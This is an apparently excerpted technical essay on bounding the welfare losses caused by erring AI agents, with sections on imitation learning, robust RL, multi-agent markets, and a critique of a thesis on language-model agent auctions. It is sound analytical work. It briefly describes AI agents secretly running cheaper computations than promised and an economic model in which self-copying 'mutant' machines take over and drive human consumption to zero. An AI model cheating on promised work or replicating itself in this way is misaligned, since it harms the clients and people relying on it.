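Later work found that programs can often avoid quadratic growth without such help. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, bound the loss by the largest possible total reward, R, times the probability that the program departs from the expert anywhere in a run. The program and the expert face the same situations until the first departure, so this probability is the same whether one measures it on the program's runs or the expert's. The bound already treats all reward after a departure as lost, so it doesn't depend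 on what the program does in unfamiliar situations.

Foster and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of demonstrations, the guaranteed limit on this probability needn't rise with the length of the task. Their result requires that:

- the expert always takes the same action in the same situation;
- the policies the program can learn include the expert's;
- the program uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do;
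- training maximises the probability of the expert's actions.

Suppose the program departs from the expert in 10% of runs, however long they are. On average, it then loses at most 10 points in a task of 100 steps and 100 points in a task of 1,000, so the bound grows linearly. This is consistent with the quadratic bound, which applies when ε is fixed, as in the constant-error model. Here ε falls as tasks get longer, from about 0.001 per step in the shorter task to about 0.0001 in the longer one.

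In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the share of the reward the program lost didn't grow with the length of the task. The quadratic term remains if the program learns a separate policy for each step. If the expert randomises, the number of demonstrations may have to grow with the square of the length.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies programs that are trained by next-token prediction but can't represent the expert's policy. In next-token prediction, the usual way to train language models, the model learns to predict each piece of text from what comes before. When the model can't represent the expert's policy, this method can multiply the smallest achievable error by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the length of the sequence. Error here means the distance between the sequences the model produces and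 those it should produce, not lost payoff.

*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens even if mistakes never lead the model into unfamiliar situations. Suppose a model generates sequences of H symbols. One in every H sequences should consist entirely of ones, and the rest should look like fair coin flips. A single parameter controls both kinds. Because training adds up the penalties over all H symbols, the rare sequences outweigh the common ones. The fitted model therefore gives each coin flip a slight bias, which is hard to detect in one flip but adds up over the whole sequence.

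For a simple class of models, Jiang and colleagues give a fast algorithm that reduces the factor from the length of the sequence to roughly its square root. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no fast algorithm that returns a model of the same class can guarantee a much smaller factor.

*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports experiments in which the learner sees only part of the situation. They also suggest that being unable to represent the expert matters more than having too few demonstrations. Errors grew strongly with task length when the learner only copied demonstrations, and less strongly when it used DAgger.

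### Which optimum to compare with

So far, the loss has been the gap between the erring agent and one that never errs. But an agent that knows it may err should sometimes choose a different plan. Suppose the firm's agent must correct the stock records. It can edit the live database, which is worth 10 if all goes well and −90 if it makes an error. Or it can work on a copy first, which is slower and worth 8 either way. If ε is the probability of an error in carrying out the edit, editing the live database is worth

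10(1 − ε) − 90ε = 10 − 100ε

on average. This is more than 8 only if ε is below 0.02. If the edit takes ten steps and an error at any of them is ruinous, ε per step must be below about 0.002.

With ε = 0.1 for the whole edit, the two possible benchmarks give very different losses:

| Plan | Average value | Loss against the error-free optimum (10) | Loss against the best plan for an agent that errs (8) |
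|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the live database | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Work on a copy | 8 | 2 | 0 |

The error-free benchmark measures what the firm would gain from an agent that never errs. An agent that works on a copy still loses 2 by this measure because of its caution. The error-aware benchmark measures what the firm could gain from better planning with the agent it has. An agent that edits the live database loses 8 by this measure, so most of the harm comes from its choice of plan.

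The benchmark also affects the measured error probability. Working on a copy is the wrong action when judged against the error-free optimum, so an agent that always does so would get an ε of 1 for the choice of plan, even though the choice is sensible whenever the agent's error probability in execution is above 0.02. Anyone who reports a "loss against the optimum" therefore needs to specify which optimum they mean. The bound εTD uses the error-free one.

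Robotics researchers have built the error-aware benchmark into the decision problem. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) define a decision process in which the agent's chosen action takes effect with probability 1 − α. With error probability α, an adversary picks the most harmful action instead, which represents the worst possible error distribution. The best policy maximises expected reward under these conditions. Tessler and colleagues prove that at least one such policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

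The adversary can plan ahead. Deleting a backup does no harm by itself, but it may be the worst available action if a second error could then destroy the original. The adversary can also pick the action the agent intended, so the value of the best policy is guaranteed for any pattern of errors in which the chance of an error never exceeds α, whatever has happened before. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) studies a version of this problem for tasks with a fixed number of steps.

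Planning for the worst errors can make an agent too cautious. Suppose only one error in ten during the live edit does any damage. With an error probability of 0.1, the live edit is worth 9 on average and is the better plan, but an agent that expects an adversary would still work on a copy.

However, in experiments with simulated robots, Tessler and colleagues found that training against an adversary improved performance even without disturbances. They also define a variant in which the adversary shifts every action and α limits the size of the error rather than its frequency. The best policy in this variant may have to be randomised.

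Caution has no value if every error costs the same amount c and affects nothing later. The best plan is then the same whether or not the agent errs, and with an exact error probability of ε the loss over T decisions is exactly εTc. Spiegler (2023), in *Behavioral Causal Inference*, uses a model with equal costs to study people who mistake correlation for causation. Each person chooses between two actions, one of which suits them, and choosing the other costs c. They choose the wrong one only if they believe it will bring about a good outcome, which in fact neither action influences. The expected welfare loss is therefore c times the probability of a wrong choice. (The ε in Spiegler's definition of equilibrium is a vanishing tremble like Selten's.)

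In this model, the error probability follows from the data people have. Suppose a supplement does nothing for health, but people who exercise are healthier. If exercisers also bought the supplement more often, others might credit it for their better health. But people with data on exercise can account for it and see that the supplement has no effect. People who don't know whether they count as exercisers can't base their purchases on exercise. Purchases therefore don't vary with exercise, so they aren't misleadingly correlated with health, and in equilibrium nobody buys the supplement.

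Spiegler proves that if the same action suits everyone and, roughly speaking, people differ only in how many variables they take into account, the loss is always zero. If they differ in which variables they take into account, the error probability can be as high as 1 and the loss as high as c.

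## Bounding the loss of social welfare when many agents err

The bound ε × D limits what one firm loses through its own agent's mistakes. When many agents share a market or a workplace, each mistake can also cost the others something. Let L be the most by which one agent's error can lower social welfare, meaning the total payoff of everyone counted. If n agents each make one decision and err with probability at most ε, then

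expected welfare loss ≤ n × ε × L,

provided that welfare would be at its highest if nobody erred. The proof swaps one agent at a time, much like the proof of the performance difference lemma:

1. Start from the actions that the agents would take without errors, and replace them with their actual actions, one agent after another.
2. Replacing the action of an agent that didn't err changes nothing. Replacing the action of one that did lowers welfare by at most L. The total loss is therefore at most L times the number of agents that erred.
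3. The average number of agents that err is the sum of their error probabilities, which is at most nε.

The third step doesn't require independent errors, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. If ten agents each err with probability ε = 0.157, the figure that Guo's thesis gives for GPT-4, and each error reduces social welfare by at most 10, then the expected loss is at most 15.7. This bound holds whether the errors are independent or always coincide.

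The second step needs more care, because L has to cover an error by one agent after others have already erred. In the earlier game with three equilibria, the players lose something only at (a, d). If they intend b and c, a single tremble causes no loss, but a second tremble after the first causes a loss of 2, so L is 2. Someone who tested only single errors would set L to 0 and wrongly predict no loss. With ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.4. The true loss is 0.02 if the players tremble independently and 0.2 if they always tremble together.

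### How the cost of one error grows with the number of agents

L includes the harm to the agent's own side, at most D, and the harm to everyone else. Azrieli and Shmaya (2011), in *Lipschitz games*, define the Lipschitz constant of a game as the most by which one player's change of strategy can alter another player's payoff. If this constant is δ, then

L ≤ D + (n − 1)δ.

*Large Games* (Gradwohl and Kalai, 2021) gives an example from the pandemic. Each of n people either stays home, which is worth h, between 0 and 1, or goes out, which is worth 1 minus the share of the others who are out. One more person outside lowers the payoff of each of the others who are out by 1/(n − 1), so the others together lose at most 1. The person who goes out by mistake also loses at most 1. L is therefore at most 2 for any number of people, and the expected loss per person is at most 2ε.

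The bound grows faster than the number of agents, however, if one error can lower every other agent's payoff by a fixed amount, for example because all the agents write to the same database. Suppose an error lowers every agent's payoff by 1 point, including that of the agent that erred. L is then n, and the bound is εn². With ε = 0.01, the bound is 1 point for ten agents and 100 points for a hundred, so each agent's share of it rises from 0.1 to 1.

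### When it matters whether errors coincide

The bound on average loss is the same however the agents' errors are related, but that relationship affects the probability of any particular outcome. The table uses an error probability of ε = 0.157 throughout.

| | Independent errors | Errors that always coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors among ten agents | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| All ten agents are correct | 18% | 84% |
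| At least five of the ten are wrong | 1.2% | 15.7% |
| A majority of three agents is wrong | 6.6% | 15.7% |

Whether society should prefer independent errors depends on how the agents' work is combined. If ten agents each make one part of a product and any faulty part ruins it, the product fails 82% of the time with independent errors and only 15.7% of the time if the errors coincide. If three agents vote on a yes-or-no question, independence is better, because the majority is wrong only when at least two agents err, which has probability 3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³, or 6.6%. If the errors coincide, the vote is no more reliable than one agent.

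A majority vote of three agents can be less reliable than one agent. Suppose that whenever any agent errs, exactly two err together, and that each of the three possible pairs does so 7.85% of the time. Each agent is still wrong 15.7% of the time, but the majority is wrong 23.6% of the time. This would require each agent to share a different weakness with each of the others. That seems unlikely for three copies of one model but is conceivable for three models with partly overlapping training data.

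An intermediate case is more realistic. Suppose 7.85% of questions mislead all the agents, and on the rest the agents err independently, just often enough to bring each agent's total error rate to 15.7%. A majority of three is then wrong 9.7% of the time. Adding voters eliminates nearly all the harm from the independent errors, but the vote is still wrong at least 7.85% of the time.

### Agents that are right for themselves and wrong for society

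In most of the definitions above, an error is a departure from what is best for the agent itself. The bound nεL assumes that play without such errors gives the highest total welfare, which is false in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, two agents that never err both defect and get 2 in total, although both cooperating would give them 6. If one of them trembles and cooperates, the total rises to 5.

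If both agents intend to defect and each trembles independently with probability ε, their expected total payoff is 2 + 6ε − 2ε². Making the agents more reliable, by cutting ε from 0.157 to 0.01, therefore raises the expected welfare loss from 3.11 to 3.94.

Now suppose a designer instructs both agents to cooperate, and they fail to do so with the same probability, 0.157.

| What both agents intend | Total without errors | Average total with ε = 0.157 | Expected welfare loss |
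|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 2 | 2.89 | 3.11 |
| Cooperate | 6 | 5.64 | 0.36 |

One player's change of action can lower the total by at most 3, from 5 to 2. With L = 3, nεL is 0.94, so the bound holds for the agents that intend to cooperate, but it fails badly for those that intend to defect. An evaluator who compared each action with the agent's own best response would still give the cooperative pair an error rate of 84%.

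One can repair the bound by adding the loss that would occur without errors. If W* is the highest possible welfare and W₀ is the welfare of error-free play, then

expected welfare loss ≤ (W* − W₀) + nεL.

For the agents that intend to defect, the bound is 4 + 0.94 = 4.94, which is valid but well above the true loss of 3.11, because their trembles reduce the loss.

Research on the price of anarchy bounds the first term. The price of anarchy is the welfare of the worst equilibrium divided by the highest possible welfare. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) studies auctions in which AI agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt. The highest bidder wins and pays its bid. An agent's value for the prompt is the reward it expects for its answer minus the cost of producing it.

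Agents in such an auction have a reason to bid less than their value. Suppose one agent values a prompt at 10 and bids 6, hoping for a profit of 4, while another values it at 8 and bids 7. The second agent wins, so social welfare is 8 instead of 10. This can happen even if neither agent made a mistake, given what it knew about the other.

In any equilibrium where nobody bids above their value, earlier work guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the highest possible welfare. If the agents' values are independent, the guarantee is 86.5%. Trivedi and colleagues show that competition also improves it. If at least two agents always value the prompt at a fraction α of the average top value or more, the guarantee is

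(1 − 1/e) + α/e,

which is 82% for α = 0.5. Such competition may fail on unusual prompts, and the paper uses ε for the probability of that. Suppose several agents reach 90% of the average top value at least nine times in ten. With two such agents the guarantee is still only 63%, but it rises to 74% with four and 84% with sixteen. In simulations based on real models' answers, the losses were often much smaller than these guarantees allow.

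These figures measure only the welfare lost to strategic bidding, so a modeller has to add the loss from errors separately. Suppose the best agent's value is always 10 and the guarantee is 82%. Strategic bidding then loses at most about 1.8 per prompt. If five bidders each err with probability 0.01 and an error can waste the whole prompt, errors add at most 5 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.5. Adding the two losses assumes that the other bidders bid as they would if nobody erred.

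### When others respond to errors

That assumption can fail even with two agents. In the joint-order problem, a single error cuts the two firms' total from 20 to 9.5, so L is 10.5 and, with ε = 0.1, nεL is 2.1. The loss of 1.9 when both firms keep trying to join is within this bound, but the loss of 2.7 when they adjust and order separately exceeds it. The extra loss comes from the firms' caution, since the trembles are no more frequent or harmful than before. To account for it, one has to set W₀ to 19, the total when both firms order separately without error.

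Responses can also reduce the harm. In the pandemic example, suppose staying home is worth 0.6. In equilibrium, 40% of people go out, and everyone gets about 0.6. If errors raise the share outside to 45%, going out is worth 0.55, and the average payoff falls to about 0.58. Others then have a reason to stay home, and when the share returns to 40%, everyone gets about 0.6 again. Whether responses help or hurt depends largely on whether agents want to do the same as others or the opposite.

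The economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen showed in 1985 that departures from the best choice can cost an individual very little but affect the whole economy much more. This is because a firm's profit hardly changes near its best price. Suppose a firm loses x² dollars by setting its price x percent too high, and its customers lose 20x dollars. At 5% too high, the firm loses $25 and its customers lose $100. At 0.1% too high, the firm loses one cent and its customers lose $2, which is 200 times as much. In Akerlof and Yellen's model, some firms leave wages and prices unchanged after the money supply changes. Their lost profit is proportional to the square of that change, but the effect on employment is proportional to the change itself.

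This argument depends on private and social interests being different. If the firm's best price were also best for society, total welfare would hardly change near that price either. When the interests differ, a small payoff slack doesn't guarantee a small loss of social welfare. Neither does a small ε × D, since L can be many times larger than D.

Hassan and Mertens (2011), in *The Social Cost of Near-Rational Investment*, estimate the difference for the stock market. Households in their model make small errors in predicting future productivity, and they tend to err in the same direction at the same time. The errors are small in size but need not be rare. Each household also learns from the stock price, because the price reflects what others know. When the average household is too optimistic, the price rises, others take this partly as good news, and the price rises further. Suppose people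 raise their expectations by 0.8 points for every point that the average rises. An initial error of 1 point then grows to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ... = 5 points. Independent errors would largely cancel across many households and so would not start this process.

In the 2016 version of the paper, these errors reduce social welfare by the equivalent of a permanent 5.31% loss of consumption, about 40 times the 0.13% that a single household would gain by avoiding them. Most of the social loss arises because households dislike waiting longer to learn about the future, so much of it depends on how the model represents people's preferences. Riskier consumption accounts for about 1.5 percentage points. The loss might be smaller if households could gather more information when prices become less reliable, which the model doesn't allow.

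Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, apply similar reasoning to AI agents that shop for people. At given prices, an agent's mistakes leave its user with a worse set of goods. The mistakes may also distort prices so that they no longer reflect what people want. Hadfield and Koh argue that prices stay accurate if each buyer is too small to affect them and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Agents that all lean towards one marketplace would violate the condition on mistakes.

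Hadfield and Koh describe a 2024 model by Dai and Koh in which distorted AI choices lower prices, and consumers can gain more from the lower prices than they lose from the mistakes. For instance, an agent that puts more weight on price than its user does gives sellers a reason to charge less. But part of consumers' gain comes at sellers' expense, so total welfare may not rise.

Ely and Szentes (2023) present a more extreme model, in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than the others, and buyers can't reliably tell them apart. In every stable equilibrium the mutants take over, and human consumption falls to zero. The bound nεL doesn't limit the loss here because it assumes a fixed number of agents and a limited loss per error, while the number of mutants grows as they copy themselves.

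### Outcomes that survive deviators

Rules that give agents no reason to respond to others' errors can prevent harmful responses. Eliaz (2002), in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, calls a player faulty if it fails to act in its own interest, whether through a mistake, inattention or malice. In a k-fault-tolerant equilibrium, each player's action is a best response whatever any k or fewer of the others do, provided the rest follow the equilibrium. This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium when k = 0, while in a game of n players, setting k = n − 1 requires each player's action to be best whatever everyone else does.

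Suppose 100 firms face the joint-order problem, and a firm that joins earns 10 times the fraction of the other 99 firms that also join. Joining tolerates up to four faulty firms, since with five it earns slightly less than the 9.5 from ordering separately. Ordering separately tolerates 94. If each firm erred with probability 0.157, about 16 would fail to join on average, which is more than joint ordering tolerates. *Beyond Dominance and Nash* scores equilibria by the number of faulty players they tolerate, but a high score doesn't imply high welfare. Ordering separately scores higher than joint ordering but leaves every firm worse off, and mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma tolerates any number of faults despite its low welfare.

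Eliaz asks when a planner who doesn't know people's preferences can design rules that lead to the outcomes the planner wants, even if up to k players deviate from the equilibrium in any way. Eliaz proves that such rules exist if the number of players, n, is at least three, k is less than n/2 − 1, and the planner's aims meet two conditions. The first, k-monotonicity, adapts a condition that the economist Eric Maskin introduced for players who don't err. The second is, roughly, that one player can't veto an outcome that all the others like best.

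With ten agents, the limit on k allows up to three faults. Eliaz makes no assumption about how likely faults are, but one can combine the result with an error probability. If the rules deliver the right outcome whenever at most k agents err, and a wrong outcome costs society at most V, then

expected welfare loss ≤ V × P(more than k agents err).

| Probability of too many errors (ε = 0.157) | Ten agents, k = 3 | 100 agents, k = 48 |
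|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 5.8% | Practically zero |
| Errors that always coincide | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| Worst possible dependence | 39% | 32% |

The last row follows from the average number of errors. If ten agents make 1.57 errors on average, four or more can err at most 1.57/4 = 39% of the time. Larger groups are thus much safer if their agents err independently, but little or no safer if their agents err together.

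Large games may tolerate faults without any special design. In *Fault tolerance in large games*, Gradwohl and Reingold (2014) note that a Nash equilibrium in general offers no protection against irrational players, but they show that two kinds of large games resist such players, as well as coalitions and players moving at different times. In anonymous games, a player's payoff depends on how many others take each action but not on who they are. In what they call λ-continuous games, one player has only a limited influence on another.

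If each faulty player can change another player's payoff by at most δ, then m of them can lower the payoff from that player's equilibrium action by at most mδ and raise the payoff from an alternative by at most mδ. The player can therefore gain at most 2mδ by abandoning the equilibrium. With δ = 1/(n − 1) and payoffs between 0 and 1, ten faulty players among 10,001 would let another player gain at most 0.002 by changing actions. In the constant-error model, however, the number of faulty players grows with the size of the game. At ε = 0.157, about 1,570 of the 10,001 would err, and the limit would be 0.31, about the same as in a game a tenth the size.

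Results of this kind usually allow some slack in payoffs. *Fault Tolerant Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2020) describes one such definition, in which players deviate only if they gain at least ε, and then studies the stricter case where ε is zero. Azrieli and Shmaya use ε in the same sense when they prove that games with a small enough Lipschitz constant have an approximate equilibrium in which no player randomises.

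### One agent that doesn't learn

All of this assumes that the agents know which actions to intend. If they have to find the right actions by trial and error, a single agent that doesn't learn can mislead the rest. *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, published in October 2026, examines a learning rule that normally leads players to the highest total payoff, although each sees only its own actions and payoffs. A contented player repeats its usual action and very rarely tries another. If its payoff changes, it will probably become discontented and act at random until it accepts a new outcome, which it does more readily when its payoff is high. The paper's ε controls how often players experiment and which outcomes they accept. As ε goes to zero, the players spend almost all their time at a combination of actions that maximises welfare.

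The rule works because players who do badly start to act at random, which disturbs the others. It therefore requires that any group of players can affect the payoff of someone outside the group. If one player always acts at random, the others never settle down, so every combination of actions comes up equally often in the long run.

A player who never changes its action can do even more damage. In one example with three players, the best outcome gives them 0, 0.9 and 0.1, for a total of 1.0. The third player always takes its action from this outcome, so it never errs by the standard of social welfare. But because it doesn't react, the first player no longer suffers when the second does badly. The first player then switches to an action that raises its own payoff from 0 to 0.1, and the total falls to 0.2.

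The paper proves that no learning rule based only on a player's own actions and payoffs can withstand such a deviant in every game of this type, and that if such a rule always leads to the highest total payoff, a player would gain by abandoning it in some game. Some rules may still be robust in a particular market, and the paper suggests that letting players communicate could help. These deviants differ from agents that tremble now and then. The learning rule works despite rare departures, which it needs for experiments, but it fails when a player never responds.

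### Bounding the size of errors

Counting errors works poorly when most of them are cheap. In the *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing*, sellers of language-model services estimate how likely the buyer is to accept their answer, and the buyer picks the seller with the highest estimated surplus. If every estimate is within e of the truth, the buyer loses at most 2e by picking the wrong seller: at most e from overrating the one it picks and at most e from underrating the best one. The paper derives a bound of this form,

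expected welfare loss ≤ 2V × s × (M₁ + M₂),

where V is the value of a successful answer and s is the steepest slope of the curve that converts a quality score into a probability of success. M₁ and M₂ are the typical sizes of the errors in the buyer's evaluation and the sellers' predictions. For the logistic curve, a common choice, s is 1/4. With V = 20 and typical errors of 0.2 on each side, the loss is at most 4. If the buyer's and the sellers' errors point in opposite directions, for both the best seller and the chosen one, they partly cancel. Only the larger of M₁ and M₂ then counts, and the bound falls to 2.

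Unlike nεL, this bound doesn't grow with the number of sellers, provided the largest typical error among them stays the same. It also allows for frequent mistakes. In the paper's simulation, the best seller offers a surplus of 5.25 and the second best 4.81. A buyer who picked the second best half the time would have an error probability of 0.5 but lose only 0.22 on average. The worst seller's surplus is −1.45, so the bound ε × D would be 3.35.

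Another approach limits an agent's regret, the total amount it loses over time by not following its best policy. Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, considers an agent whose actions also affect a principal, who can pay it to act differently. Helou proves that if the agent's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, and the agent explores enough, the principal can bring the average loss of social welfare to zero in the long run. The principal first learns by trial which payments change the agent's choices, then uses them to steer it. In a simulation, a simple subsidy for a slower but cleaner route reduced pollution and raised total welfare.

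An agent with a fixed error probability ε doesn't meet Helou's condition if each mistake lowers its payoff by at least some positive amount g. Its expected regret after T rounds is then at least εgT, which grows in proportion to T.

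## A welfare theorem for a market of language-model agents, checked step by step

Theorem 5.18 in Guo's thesis applies the constant-error model to a market in which language-model agents bid for tasks. Guo concludes that the market needs two safeguards, one against dishonest bids and one against substandard work, and that together they make the welfare loss exponentially smaller than either does alone. Several steps of the proof fail, but a weaker bound of the form n × ε × L still holds, where ε is, as in the thesis, the highest probability that an agent departs from its best response.

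### The market and its three bounds

The market has n agents and m tasks. Task j is worth V_j to a client, and no task is worth more than V_max. Agent i has a competence q_ij between 0 and 1, which is the share of the task's value that it delivers. If f(j) is the agent that gets task j, social welfare is

W = Σ V_j × q_{f(j), j},

and W* is the highest welfare that any assignment achieves. For example, suppose a specialist has competence 0.9 on a $100 task and a generalist has 0.4. Welfare is $90 if the specialist gets the task and $40 if the generalist does.

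Guo considers two ways to lose welfare. First, the generalist may win the task by falsely claiming a competence of 0.95. A mechanism, meaning rules for who gets each task and who pays what, guards against such claims. Second, the specialist may win the task but run a cheaper computation than it promised, which lowers its competence by Δ, say from 0.9 to 0.8. Verification guards against this by requiring a cryptographic proof that the agent ran the agreed computation. The chance of forging a proof is about e^−κ, where κ measures the strength of the cryptography.

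| Safeguards | Claimed expected welfare loss |
|---|---|
| Mechanism only | At least Σ V_j Δ_j, which grows in proportion to m × Δ |
| Verification only | At least proportional to n × ε × V_max |
| Both | At most proportional to (ε + e^−κ) × V_max |

The bound for a market without verification is correct if every agent cheats on every task. An agent that saves money by cheating and can't be caught has a reason to cheat, even if it bid honestly. With 100 tasks worth $100 each and Δ = 0.1, the client loses $1,000. Guo calls this a worst case and notes that if agents cheat on only a fraction of the tasks, the loss shrinks in proportion.

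However, this measure of welfare, W, leaves out the agents' costs. If a cheaper computation saves the agent $12 and costs the client $10, W falls although the two together are $2 better off. W also leaves out the cost of verification. Guo estimates that a ten-second computation takes about 22 minutes with a proof.

### Mechanisms that make honesty obvious

For the market with both safeguards, Guo uses an obviously strategy-proof mechanism. In an ordinary strategy-proof mechanism, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that no other strategy does better whatever the others do, but participants may not realise this. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) therefore adds a stricter condition. At the point where an agent would first depart from honesty, the best outcome it could get by departing must be no better than the worst it could get by staying honest.

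Suppose an agent values an item at $10 in a sealed-bid auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding $10 is dominant, but it isn't obviously dominant, because an agent that bids $11 might win the item for $6, while one that bids $10 might win nothing. The agent can see that bidding $10 is dominant only by comparing the two bids separately for each possible set of rival bids.

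In a clock auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. At $8, an agent that quits gets nothing, and an agent that stays in and plans to quit at $10 gets nothing at worst. Staying in is therefore obviously dominant. Li tested three pairs of mechanisms in the laboratory. In each pair, people played the dominant strategy significantly more often in the mechanism that was obviously strategy-proof, and the difference persisted after five rounds with feedback.

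Li's definition assumes that an agent can plan all its own later moves. In *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design*, Pycia and Troyan (2023) point out that if White can always win at chess, White's winning strategy is obviously dominant, though it is far from obvious to a player. They propose stricter standards that limit how many of its own future moves an agent has to plan. In a clock auction, an agent needs to plan only one move ahead, because it can stay in now and plan to quit at its next turn. An agent that can't plan even one move ahead may need a posted price, which it accepts or refuses once.

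According to Pycia and Troyan, this strictest standard also works for agents that worry about trembles. In a clock auction, an agent that might forget to quit at $10 has some reason to leave early, but with a posted price it has no later move to get wrong.

Guo requires honesty to be obvious within a lookahead of two steps and builds the mechanism from "millipede games", in which agents take turns accepting an outcome on offer or passing. Pycia and Troyan show that such games cover all obviously strategy-proof mechanisms in settings without payments, but Guo's market has payments. For a single item with payments, Li shows that the mechanism must be a generalised clock auction, and Pycia and Troyan show that agents in such an auction need to plan only one move ahead. A limited lookahead is therefore no obstacle when the market has only one task.

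### Errors within the horizon and errors caused by prompts

Even in such a mechanism, a language model may fail to act honestly. Guo splits the probability of this into two parts:

ε ≤ ε₁ + ε₂.

Here ε₁ is the chance that the agent misses the best action even though that action lies within its horizon, and ε₂ is the chance that the wording of the prompt reverses the agent's preference between the honest action and another. The sum ε₁ + ε₂ is a union bound, so it holds whether or not the two errors are independent.

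Suppose the honest action is worth at least $100 more than any alternative, and changes in wording shift the agent's valuation with a standard deviation of $5. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its average, puts the chance of a reversal at no more than (5/100)² = 0.0025 per decision. Over T decisions,

ε₂ ≤ T × σ²/δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the shift and δ is the smallest margin in favour of honesty. Guo recommends T ≤ 10 and σ/δ ≤ 0.05, so ε₂ should be at most 10 × 0.05² = 0.025. Two of the four models that Guo tested exceed this:

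| Model | ε₁ | ε₂ | Is ε₂ within 0.025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.138 | 0.019 | Yes |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.112 | 0.015 | Yes |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.176 | 0.031 | No |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.193 | 0.027 | No |

Llama-3's total would reach 0.031 only with at least 13 decisions at the recommended ratio, or with a ratio of at least 0.056 over ten decisions. The estimates come from *GTBench*, whose games probably didn't satisfy limits meant for a market. Guo nevertheless presents the totals for Llama-3 and Mixtral as bounds that hold under those limits.

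ε₁ and ε₂ also have different units. ε₂ covers all T decisions, but Guo's appendix describes ε₁ as the share of individual decisions at which the agent errs. If an agent has an independent 13.8% chance of erring at each decision, it has a 77% chance of erring at least once in ten decisions. ε₁ and ε₂ can be added only if ε₁ is the chance of at least one error in the auction.

### Do VCG auctions fail for language models?

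Guo turns to obviously strategy-proof mechanisms partly because of a theorem stating that the classic alternative, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, fails. VCG chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each agent for the harm its presence does to the others. The theorem concerns a model that prefers outcome a under one prompt and outcome b under another. Guo argues that an agent with the first prompt can gain by reporting the values it would have under the second.

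The proof has a sign error. The standard VCG payment is

(the others' value for the best outcome without the agent) − (the others' value for the chosen outcome),

but Guo subtracts in the opposite order. With a single item, VCG is the second-price auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, as Bade and Gonczarowski (2016), in *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness*, describe it. If that bid is $7, Guo's formula pays the winner $7 instead of charging it.

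Suppose several firms must choose between early and late delivery of a shared shipment. Early delivery is worth 10 to one firm's agent and 7 to the others together, while late delivery is worth 8 to the agent and 3 to the others. If the agent reports its values honestly, early delivery wins by 17 to 11. Under a different prompt, the agent would value early delivery at 2 and late delivery at 10. If it reports those values instead, late delivery wins by 13 to 9. Without this agent, the others would choose early delivery and get 7.

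| | Honest report (early) | False report (late) |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the agent | 10 | 8 |
| Standard payment | 7 − 7 = 0 | 7 − 3 = 4 |
| Payoff with the standard payment | 10 | 4 |
| Payment in Guo's proof | 7 − 7 = 0 | 3 − 7 = −4 |
| Payoff with that payment | 10 | 12 |

The reversed payment rewards the agent for harming the others, so lying can raise the agent's payoff. Let D be the amount by which the agent prefers a to b, and let A be the amount by which the others together prefer a to b. With Guo's sign, a false report that switches the outcome from a to b changes the agent's payoff by A − D, which is positive whenever A exceeds D. With the standard sign, the change is −(D + A). VCG chose a when the agent was honest because a had at least as high a total value as b, so D + A can't be negative. Lying therefore never raises the agent's payoff under the standard sign, whatever prompt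 the agent has.

Guo claims only that the failure occurs for some prompts, not necessarily typical ones, and assumes that agents know their valuations under the prompt they have. But that assumption, together with the standard payment, is enough to make honesty a dominant strategy.

Prompts make it unclear whose valuation counts as the agent's own. Suppose the agent's prompt gives it values of 10 for early delivery and 8 for late delivery, but the firm that uses it values them at 2 and 10. The agent reports its prompted values truthfully, and the mechanism chooses early delivery. By the firm's values, early delivery is worth 2 + 7 = 9 in total and late delivery is worth 10 + 3 = 13, so social welfare falls by 4. The agent's ε is still zero, because it played a best response to its prompt. Changing the payments wouldn't give the mechanism the firm's values.

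If the firm writes the whole prompt and understands the auction, VCG gives it a reason to make the prompt match its own values. A platform that adds its own instructions to the prompt may have no such reason. Anyone estimating ε therefore has to state whether they are measuring errors against the values in the prompt or the user's own values.

### Agents that never err can still choose badly

Guo first argues that the loss in a market with verification but no mechanism is at most n × ε × V_max. This step assumes that each agent departs from the socially optimal choice of task with probability ε. Guo cites the definition of (k*, ε)-rationality as support, but that definition concerns the agent's own best response.

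Suppose the client pays $20 for each of two tasks, and each agent has time for only one. The hard task is worth $100 to the client and the easy one $10. The specialist has competence 0.9 on the hard task, the generalist has 0.4, and both have 1 on the easy task. The specialist chooses first. The hard task would cost it $15 and the easy one $5, so it earns more by taking the easy one. That leaves the hard task to the generalist, which can do it for less than $20. Welfare is 40 + 10 = $50, although swapping the tasks would have given 90 + 10 = $100. Neither agent makes a mistake, so ε = 0 and the supposed upper limit on the loss is zero.

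As with the prisoner's dilemma earlier, the bound needs the extra term W* − W₀, the loss when nobody errs, which is $50 here. A good mechanism reduces this term. If the client pays $40 for the hard task, the specialist earns $25 from it and only $15 from the easy one, so it takes the hard task and welfare rises to $100. Guo's bound omits the term, so it leaves out the main benefit of a mechanism.

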